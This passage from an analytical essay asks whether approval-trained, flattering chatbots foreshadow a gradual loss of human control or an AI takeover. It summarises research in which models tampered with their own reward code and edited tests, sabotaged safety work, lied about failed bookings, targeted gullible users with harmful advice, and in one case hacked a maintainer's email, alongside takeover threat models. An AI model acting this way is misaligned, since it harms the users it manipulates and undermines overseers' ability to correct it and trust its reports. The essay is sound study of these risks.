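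The bottom row is the ordinary view's best answer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to follow the pattern of social media, where competition made things worse. If that is common, repairs could weaken without society losing control of anything, and the same observation would raise the probability of the gradual scenario to only 27%. The calculation also groups together everyone who rejects that scenario, including people who expect a catastrophe from AI systems that plan.

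Narayanan and Kapoor have warned their own sympathizers about a similar mistake. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that interest in their thesis surged after the release of GPT-5, apparently in part because the model had disappointed people. One product shouldn't much strengthen or weaken a thesis about what happens over decades.

### Observations that would separate the two views

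The most informative repairs are those that hurt a company's business. Restoring last week's model costs little, and may even help business if users are complaining. It would be stronger evidence of an ordinary product failure if a company found that a less flattering chatbot served people better but lost 5% of its daily users, and kept it anyway while its competitors chose more flattering ones. A law that forced all of them to accept such losses, and stayed in force despite years of lobbying, would also be strong evidence.

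If this is an ordinary product failure, users, journalists and testers should keep finding faults about as fast as companies introduce them. In the gradual scenario, obvious faults will become rare and satisfaction will rise while people's lives get worse in ways that companies don't measure. Researchers could detect this only by tracking outcomes that nobody uses for training, such as whether people who took a chatbot's advice about a job were glad of it two years later. A published flattery score would probably work only until companies started training models to do well on it.

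Companies will probably hand more of the repair work to AI, but that alone won't settle much. Shulman expected AI to help with repairs, and Christiano expected repair to become one more task that machines optimize for a score. To find out who was right, people would have to check slowly by hand, with expert help, whether a sample of the repairs did what they appeared to do.

A quick repair would also be stronger evidence against the gradual scenario if it came later and involved a more powerful system. Suppose that in 2035 a government discovers that the AI system drafting its welfare rules has been optimizing for approval ratings, and removes it within a month despite objections from every agency that depends on it. If such a removal has a 0.2 chance under the gradual scenario and a 0.8 chance otherwise, it would lower the probability of that scenario from 20% to about 6%.

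## The case that the danger lies in AI systems that plan

The first two views differ on whether companies will keep repairing their chatbots, but neither involves a chatbot resisting repair. On a third view, people would lose control to AI systems that do resist. Such a system would have its own aim and plan how to achieve it. It would have a reason to avoid repair, because it can't do that once someone has switched it off or changed its aim. It would also have a reason to seek power, meaning to acquire influence or resources because they help it achieve its aim.

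The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on this danger, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), focuses on power-seeking instead of misaligned AI in general. The danger requires a system that makes plans, compares them by some standard, and models the world well enough to predict that power would be useful. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on users' heart reactions and added needless goodbyes, was not this kind of system.

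The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argues in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) that an AI system better than humans at everything would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build such a system with anything like their current understanding. The argument doesn't depend on chatbots that please people, but someone who accepts it could still learn from them if their flattery showed how training gives a system aims that nobody chose.

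### Five ways the world could get stuck

If a permanent loss of control always requires power-seeking AI, then Christiano's gradual scenario is at most an early stage of the power-seeking one. Readers of his 2019 post argued about this for years. In the gradual scenario, Part I of the post, AI systems don't directly kill everyone, so the catastrophe is lasting only if the world gets stuck on a bad course. Clarke (2020) found the post unclear about why this would happen and proposed five mechanisms in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*.

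The first is short-term incentives. A police chief may keep using crime-predicting software despite realizing it is biased, because the department's crime figures would be worse without it. Companies and governments face the same problem when their rivals use AI and they don't.

The second is regulatory capture. People who profit from systems that optimize for proxies will lobby to protect them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019.

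The situation is also ambiguous, because the official figures look excellent and anyone who thinks something is going wrong may have only a vague feeling as evidence.

Clarke explains the fourth mechanism, dependency and deskilling, by comparing AI to electricity. If research showed that using electricity would make the distant future worse, people would look for changes to the grid and try to refute the research, but they would be very unlikely to give electricity up. If they depended on AI in the same way, they might also have closed most medical and law schools, leaving few humans able to take the work back.

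The last mechanism is opposition from the AI systems themselves, and its form depends on how general they are. A police system that only has to minimize complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could distract its opponents with side issues, or cut funding for research on AI that pursues goals that are hard to measure.

Clarke thought the first three mechanisms would make people more dependent on AI and delay a fix, while the last two could make the situation permanent. Rohin Shah agreed in a comment that dependency and opposition were his main reasons for expecting lock-in.

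### The reply that only power-seeking makes it permanent

Another forum commenter argued that none of the five leads to a permanent catastrophe unless the AI seeks power. Dependency makes AI hard to give up, but it doesn't make a bad system hard to replace, just as people who depend on electricity can still rewire their houses. The commenter's example was YouTube, which started with an algorithm that maximized clicks and later changed it to learn from human feedback.

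The commenter argued that two of the other mechanisms, short-term incentives and ambiguity, already exist, and that without power-seeking AI there is no obvious reason for them to be much worse in a few hundred years. Regulatory capture, in the commenter's view, is a problem with the people who control AI, so making AI do what its makers want wouldn't solve it. The commenter considered the remaining mechanism, opposition, to be the same thing as power-seeking.

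Christiano largely agreed. He said that he too counts the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking. He thought that without such power-seeking, the trouble with bad metrics would be a missed chance to do better, more like the failures of the education system.

Clarke's own historical examples give this reply quite a lot of support. Farming may have made the average life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics and poorer diets, and communities that had grown too large to live by hunting couldn't go back. But farmers also had greater political and military power than foragers and displaced them. In New Zealand, each Māori tribe had good reason to sell land to the British for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Around 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. The British later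 broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep what they had gained. In both cases, people with aims of their own helped make the loss permanent. In Clarke's remaining example, climate change, the physics of the climate makes the loss permanent, and chatbots have no obvious equivalent.

However, the guns and crops in these examples had no aims. A company or government could act as the British did while using AI that does exactly what it is told. The reply excludes this possibility because it isn't a failure of alignment. That is fair in an argument about what alignment researchers should work on, but a society that a few companies steer for their own benefit has lost control even if their AI always obeys them.

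The reply also assumes that people can still identify and fix problems, but in the gradual scenario they are losing this ability. YouTube showed that a company can replace a metric, but people also have to be able to tell whether the new metric is better. Human feedback is another proxy, and it is the same kind of signal that can teach a chatbot to flatter.

The strength of the reply depends largely on how long the damage has to last. The commenter was asking about existential catastrophe, which here means a permanent loss of humanity's ability to choose a better future. Fifty years of bad government by metrics, followed by a recovery, wouldn't qualify, though most people who lived through it would say that society had lost control. The reply is a good argument that AI without aims can't permanently remove that ability by itself, but it doesn't rule out such AI helping to cause a long and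 very damaging loss of control.

### Feeds, toasters and A/B tests

The AI researcher Richard Ngo at first took Part I to be about narrow systems that don't plan. In the discussion under Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness or agency. He also confirmed that the systems in Part I understand the world in detail and adapt their behavior to reach goals. The trial and error is done by people, who choose among systems by their results without understanding what goes on inside them.

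Ngo suggested that Facebook's news feed steers the future in a weak sense, toward political polarization. Christiano thought it did so only about as much as a toaster steers the world toward more toast, because any polarization would be a side effect of getting clicks, and improving the feed wouldn't reliably make it better at polarizing. He considered A/B testing much closer to real steering. If a company tested its product on more people and over longer periods, it would push the world toward whatever it was selecting for.

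By this standard, a company steers when it picks each new version of its chatbot by how many users return. But it steers through its testing procedure, and the chatbot itself may still have no aim.

Christiano agreed with Ngo that such procedures can steer the very distant future only if what a system learns in training generalizes to much longer periods. Developers can't train a system on tasks that last decades, so they will train it on shorter ones. A system that learned to pursue a goal over 100 days might go on to pursue something similar over 10,000 days. A measure that its developers used for convenience would then have become the system's long-term aim. Christiano thought it was an open empirical question whether training generalizes like this, and acknowledged that it might instead generalize in the way people want.

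Ngo still couldn't see why people wouldn't keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones. Christiano's answer was mostly about time. He said the problem might be very hard, and he found it plausible that massive investment in solving it would come only five to ten years before progress became explosive. He also said that the slow scenario might end in something abrupt.

### Christiano's position in November 2026

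Christiano now thinks much less time is left. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and gave two reasons for alarm in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). The first is automated AI research. Once AI can do all of this research, each improvement yields more and better automated researchers, who then make further improvements. Six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

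Christiano's other reason is that companies use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward. This could motivate an agent to undermine human control, seek power and hide what it has done, in pursuit of goals that were correlated with reward during training. He thinks recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility. In September he estimated the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

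His language was stronger by November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him opening his lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions, and neither you nor Donald Trump could stop them, just as you alone could not stop the US military. He put the chance of this at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. He hoped that governments would lower the risk by slowing development.

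A week later, on Patel's podcast, he put the risk of a takeover within a year at about 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes a higher figure from the lectures, "maybe 20 percent" within a year, but that figure covers more than a takeover. It was the chance that misaligned AI would prevent a listener from living normally, including through collateral damage.

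These figures more than doubled in ten weeks, and their exact values deserve little weight. Christiano wrote in September that he had no model that would produce precise or stable estimates. The figures still show what worries him, and flattering chatbots are a very small part of it.

In the British safety test that Christiano described in Toronto, an agent invented a supporter for its malicious code. Field reports that it also hacked the email of the person who maintained the software. This behavior has a common root with flattery, since a chatbot and an agent may each find an unintended way to score well. But the heart-trained chatbot didn't have to get past anyone, because its score came from the user it was talking to.

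Persuasion could still matter in a takeover. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that a system working against a government could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and leave the public unsure whether AI, the government or a tech company was to blame. This would presumably be easier for a system that millions of people already confided in and trusted for advice. Chatbots without aims might therefore help a later system that had them, though this is speculation and Christiano's argument doesn't depend on it.

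### How slow the slow story was meant to be

In 2019 Christiano described a slow decline, and in 2026 a takeover within three years, but his comments under the original post suggest that he had not changed his mind. He said there that Part I was in one sense misleading. It described the last period when people could still have done something, but that period "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. He expected a robot takeover shortly afterward, perhaps on the order of a year later.

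He gave Part I so much space because he thought the important mistakes would happen there. He wrote that by the time robot armies are killing people it is far too late, and that people using common sense would blame the point where everything got out of control. He also thought that badly specified goals alone wouldn't soon produce killer robots, because people could probably train systems to avoid anything that looks terrible on video. He thought the reason to worry about an AI system killing everyone was that it might develop its own aims during training.

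So the picture of a decline lasting decades comes largely from Christiano's readers. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Christiano's current outlook is very close to what he might have said in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's optimism may have changed more than his story. In 2019 his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, but he now says the industry isn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

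A short slow period would weaken the case that chatbots are the scenario's first stage. Flattery would have to change people's judgment enough to weaken courts, elections or regulators, which would probably take many years. Events may also happen in a different order than in the 2019 post, where AI systems spread through policing, lawmaking and the economy before humans lose control. If AI research is automated first, the decisive events could happen inside a few companies while most of the economy still runs on human labor, and the world described in Part I might barely begin to develop.

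But Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year leaves a two-in-three chance that it takes longer, even if nobody slows down. If governments slowed AI sharply, as he wants, ordinary chatbots would have more time to change people and institutions. His short timeline makes the gradual scenario less urgent by comparison, but it isn't an argument that the scenario is wrong.

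### Delusions as evidence of unintended aims

Some people have become delusional, or more delusional, during long conversations with a chatbot that kept agreeing with them. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), part of the online material for a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats these cases as evidence about what training puts into a model. It claims that chatbots often behave in ways that tend to get affirmation from psychotic users, even when lasting harm is clearly likely, but it doesn't claim that they have a mature, strategic preference for getting it.

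Some of these people may have become ill anyway. According to the MIRI page, ChatGPT had nearly 200 million daily users in August 2025, and about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives. If the first episodes of those roughly 6 million users were spread evenly over sixty years, about 100,000 of them would fall ill every year even if chatbots had no effect. A few hundred cases therefore can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis.

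MIRI replies that this objection misses the point, because the evidence is what the chatbot did. It asks the reader to imagine a man who says that inflaming someone's psychosis is bad, but does it. Few people would want to give such a man any power, even if his victim had been about to break down anyway.

A chatbot may give a sensible answer to a general question about psychosis and a terrible one late in a long conversation. This is a good reason not to trust it, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot has aims. We would assume that a person who did this wanted something, since people who know better usually have a motive. The chatbot may do it simply because training shaped its behavior differently in the two situations. Training for approval could make it agree with the user whether or not it has aims.

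A habit of agreeing should fade if developers retrain the model so that agreement no longer earns reward, and it shouldn't lead to new tactics. An aim could lead the model to try unfamiliar behavior that serves the same end, such as persuading a user to hide the conversations from a doctor who would object to them. Experiments in which models learn to single out susceptible users come somewhat closer to showing an aim than the delusion cases do, but even those models might have learned only that certain answers work on certain people.

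### From flattery to tampering

Flattery could also matter because it might lead to increasingly serious habits. In the 2024 Anthropic paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues tested this by training a language model on a series of tasks where it could earn reward dishonestly. In the early tasks, it could match a user's political views or praise poor work. Later, it could alter a checklist to make an unfinished job look finished. The researchers then gave it a task it had never trained on, where it could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

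The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of these it also changed the tests that would have exposed it. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, though at the first model's rate it would have done so about 137 times. Training the model not to flatter people reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

This was an early and rather striking result, but it has limited relevance to ordinary chatbots. The full series of tasks included falsifying a checklist, so the 45 cases don't show that flattery alone leads to tampering. The researchers also built the tasks to be easy to cheat on, and their model was far weaker than today's models.

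Later work found a larger effect, though it began with a different kind of cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

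Ordinary safety training then made this model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its other misbehavior mostly disappeared. So whether cheating leads to other misbehavior may depend on whether the model learns to see the cheating as acceptable.

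These experiments support Christiano's concern about training for high scores much better than they support a specific concern about flattery. They also suggest that conversation is poor evidence of whether a chatbot has dangerous aims, because a chatbot that is polite and honest in conversation could still misbehave as an agent, and one that flatters users may have no aims at all.

### What the missing planner counts against

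The chatbots in the Meta and Chai experiments did not plan their flattery, which counts against calling them small versions of an AI takeover. A system that doesn't plan can't hide its intentions or wait for a good moment to act. A chatbot's popularity is therefore very weak evidence about the danger of power-seeking AI, however many people the chatbot misleads.

The lack of a planner counts for much less against the gradual scenario, because that scenario starts without one. We would also expect no planner in an ordinary product failure, so its absence can't help anyone choose between a gradual loss of control and a product failure.

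The lack of a planner matters most for the fourth link in the chain, which is that something resists repair. If permanent lock-in usually requires power-seeking AI, as Christiano now believes, then evidence of flattery barely changes p₄, the chance that this link holds. Evidence about p₄ has to come from systems that can detect and resist attempts to repair them, or from companies that resist those attempts on a system's behalf.

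The line between chatbots and agents is also getting less useful, because companies sell the same models as both. Claude chats with millions of people, and a Claude agent deceived the software maintainer in the British test. Researchers could test the distinction directly by taking a model that approval training has made flattering, running it as an agent with access to its retraining data, and telling it that its developers are about to make it less agreeable. If it left the data alone, that would be some evidence that its flattery was only a habit. If it secretly edited the data, the flattering chatbot and the system that plans would no longer be separate cases.

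## What training on a measurable stand-in does to a chatbot

A chatbot can learn to flatter people without planning to, because training selects whatever behavior scores well. In the first two links of the chain, someone trains a chatbot to optimize a proxy, and the proxy diverges from what people value. Nobody seriously disputes the first link, since Meta and Chai have published the details. The second is harder to establish. A bad proxy might only waste a company's effort, but the gradual scenario requires that it make something people value worse when companies optimize it as hard as they actually do.

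### What happens to everything the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modeled a person who cares about several attributes of the world and asks a machine to improve it. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person can't write down everything they care about, so the machine gets a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy reaches its maximum.

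They proved that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If honesty is missing from the proxy and still above its floor, the machine can reduce honesty slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase something the proxy measures. That would raise the proxy, so the process hasn't settled. The argument works even if the machine has no concept of honesty.

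The paper's example is a social media feed whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The feed's value is the sum of its scores on these four things. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimize only revenue and engagement quality.

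As a made-up example, suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and no attribute can go below zero. As the software shifts resources toward the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, and the project looks like a success. But the proxy, revenue plus engagement, is only 10 and can still go up, so the software continues until those two are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy rose the whole way.

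Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when such losses have no limit. Roughly, this happens when any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and some neglected attribute can fall a long way. Diminishing returns make unlimited losses more likely, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while each further loss of well-being does more harm.

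Chatbots fit these assumptions loosely. A newer chatbot can be both more pleasant and more accurate than an older one, though the two qualities conflict in some conversations, such as when a user is proud of a bad business plan. The theoretical model also assumes a machine that never stops optimizing, while a company stops training a chatbot when it likes the results.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the theorem about floors but disputes the condition for serious losses. One of his objections is that the condition can hold even when optimizing the proxy leaves people better off. Suppose we care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Total value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit us to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A machine that maximizes happiness alone reaches about x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with 3 of each, total value falls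 from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, there was less beauty to lose, and total value rises from 4 to 4.25.

Neth also objects that the condition excludes too much. It can't hold on any scale of value with a limit on how bad things can get, yet a proxy can do the same kind of damage on such a scale.

He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some neglected feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. In that case, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, only requires that the best possible state has more than the minimum of some neglected feature. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy misses the best state but may still improve on the present one.

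The difference between these conditions matters a lot for chatbots because their starting point is low. A base model that only continues text is not much use to most people, and training on human ratings has made such models far more helpful. In Neth's second example, the world ends up 0.25 better than it started but about 2.4 worse than it could have been. Training on approval could similarly leave chatbots better than they were but much worse than they could be. To show that it makes chatbots worse than they were, critics need a case where a later version served people less well than an earlier one. An obvious candidate is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, which had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

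Both sets of results are about the long run. They don't include a rate of decline, and a company that stops training early may never see a decline.

### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how soon the decline starts. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements this required, so the researchers replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these choices. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and checked the results against the gold model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

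To describe the curve, they needed a measure of how far the training had gone. They used KL divergence, which compares how likely the trained model and the original are to give each answer. It is zero if the two behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favors answers that the original would rarely have given. If d is the square root of this number, the true reward after reinforcement learning closely follows

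R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here log is the natural logarithm, α sets how fast the true reward climbs, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the true reward peaks when log d = (α − β)/β. It falls back to its starting value when log d = α/β.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = e³, or about 20, and falls to zero at d = e⁴, or about 55. For simplicity, the table assumes that the proxy rises by one point for each unit of d. In the experiments, it also rose roughly linearly once training had gone far enough.

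| Distance from the starting model (d) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.1 |
| 55 | 55 | −0.1 |
| 80 | 80 | −7.6 |

Someone watching only the proxy sees nothing unusual at d = 20. Between d = 20 and d = 40, the proxy doubles while the true reward falls by more than a third.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so Gao and colleagues could optimize further against them before the true score fell. More comparisons also helped, although the reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000. A larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one against the same reward model. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study compared only two sizes.

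Gao and colleagues' curve is weaker evidence about flattery than it looks, though it is often used that way. The gold model stands in for raters' judgments, so the curve shows that optimizing for predicted approval eventually lowers actual approval. A company would probably notice that, because its users would complain or leave. With flattery, actual approval rises too. When Meta raised the weight on hearts, users left more of them, but the separate helpfulness score fell. Measured by hearts, Meta had not overoptimized, and a more accurate model of hearts wouldn't have helped. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between what raters choose and what people actually want, and name it as the main limitation of their work.

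Later research has extended the curve to newer methods without closing that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The same formula fits them well, with GPT-4's judgments used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for the tendency toward long answers, a common way to game such judgments, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

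Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much the supply of ratings matters. In their theory, the best achievable gain in true reward grows like

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons that people have made between answers and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. A developer who allows more divergence than the data can support risks training the chatbot on the proxy's mistakes. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak: if log M is the limit, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the achievable gain by only about 22%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward followed this pattern closely. However, a large reward model again took the place of human raters, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing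 answers without training a chatbot on the scores.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

To study flattery, researchers need raters who sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated such raters with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, who rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

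The users came to the chatbot in four kinds of situation:

- Some wanted support for a harmful habit such as gambling or drinking, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- Some were unsure whether to try something risky, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Some asked political questions, and it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.
- Some asked it to book a flight or a hotel when the booking system was down. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

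The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. Flattery learned only from polite writing in the original training data wouldn't have grown with each round of ratings. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments every user rewarded bad advice, which isn't realistic. The researchers therefore repeated the conversations about harmful habits with a mixed group in which as few as 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, and the profiles of this minority implied that they were gullible or relied heavily on their therapist. The chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also learned to do this when the two groups' profiles differed in other ways and never mentioned gullibility.

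When only 2% of users reward bad advice, the harm is easy to miss. A tester who tried the chatbot with 50 randomly chosen users would have a better than one in three chance of meeting none of the susceptible ones. The trained chatbot also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

This kind of targeting is a danger specific to training on user feedback, because users tell the chatbot about their jobs, marriages and worries and may later click the thumbs-up. The chatbot usually has no information about the paid annotators who grade its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

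The researchers also had one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before it answered. The chatbot nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so these justifications don't establish whether the chatbot was trying to manipulate anyone. They do suggest that asking a chatbot for its reasons would be a poor way to find out.

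Every user in these experiments was a language model, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The booking system always failed. In the conversations about risky choices, users who took the risk always enjoyed it, which raised their ratings. The results show that ordinary training can teach a chatbot to identify and exploit users who reward bad advice, but not how many real people would reward such advice or how bad it could be. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions, though much less was at stake than in a conversation about addiction.

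### Winning sales, votes and attention

The chatbots in that study needed the approval of one person at a time, while *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked at models that compete for an audience. "Moloch" is a nickname for competition that pushes everyone toward results that nobody wants. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions of each, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

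Another language model then checked the messages for problems. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
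| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The problems increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The unsupported details were often small. A pitch for a watch case called it silicone when the product description named no material, and a post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

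The paper's summary makes these changes sound larger than they are. It reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Those figures are for Qwen, whose posts won about 57.5% of contests against its untrained version, while the share with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. That is a real increase, but Llama's posts became more accurate under the same training and also won more often. The summary's other pairs of numbers don't belong together, because the rise in sales comes from one training method and the rise in deceptive marketing from the other, while the election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation and populism.

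In sales, training barely helped Qwen win, yet its misrepresentations rose by 40%, so the added deception can't have been a trade-off for greater success. Some of the increase may come from training a model on its own writing. El and Zou could test this by training another copy on messages picked at random. If its misrepresentations rose just as much, the simulated customers would not be the cause.

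One test used real people, who compared product descriptions from the trained and untrained versions of Llama and chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). So training had made the descriptions more appealing to real people. It is unclear whether false details caused this preference, since only a small percentage of the pitches contained any.

These models also served the interests of someone other than the reader. A seller profits directly from a customer's mistake, while a company that sells subscriptions may lose a customer who notices that its advice was bad. The study is therefore closer to Christiano's picture of corporations manipulating their customers than to a chatbot flattering its users.

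### Real people and political persuasion

Christiano's first example was that persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told most of the models to win the participant over to a particular side. The study covered 707 issues, and the researchers used language models and professional fact-checkers to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

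Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The more persuasive models moved opinions by roughly 10 points compared with people who had no such conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

One method the researchers used to make models more persuasive resembled the one Chai used to lengthen conversations. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. The best commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. Training on the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference.

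Models persuaded best when the researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence. This instruction produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also raised the number of checkable claims that one version of GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. Tailoring the argument to the participant's background added less than half a point, so these models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information.

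Where the training and the instructions made models more persuasive, which was the measured goal, they also made them less accurate, which people valued but nobody was scoring. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this pattern. Here it occurred with real people and under very little optimization pressure. By the standard formula, choosing the best of 12 replies gives a KL divergence of log 12 − 11/12, or about 1.6, so d, its square root, is only about 1.25. Gao and colleagues went as far as choosing the best of 60,000. A neglected quality can evidently start to decline long before anyone pushes the proxy to an extreme. Neth's condition allows for this too, since it doesn't require an initial improvement before the decline.

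The experiment is still an imperfect test of Christiano's example, because a model's claims can become less accurate without leaving people less well informed. Suppose a model used to make 10 claims, 8 of them true, and now makes 25, 18 of them true. Its accuracy has dropped from 80% to 72%, but the listener has heard ten more true claims and five more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's opinions, not whether they understood the issue better, which is the hard-to-measure half of Christiano's pair. A one-sided argument can also mislead people without containing any false claims.

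In Christiano's account, machine learning would search for whatever raises a score. Here, a person produced much of the effect by typing an instruction. Searching for higher scores worked well on weaker models but added little to the strongest. This supports the claim that chatbots can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but gives less support to the claim that machine optimization is the cause.

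Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The difference presumably came from the later stages of training, which OpenAI doesn't describe in detail. It would be worrying if the newer version had become more persuasive as a by-product of learning to please its users, but the experiment can't show whether that happened.

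### Remedies that helped and remedies that moved the problem

The simplest remedy is to optimize less strongly for the stand-in. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting point worked much like stopping the training early. Optimizing less protects well against the falling part of their curve, but it only reduces the other kind of damage, as Meta's moderate weight on hearts did.

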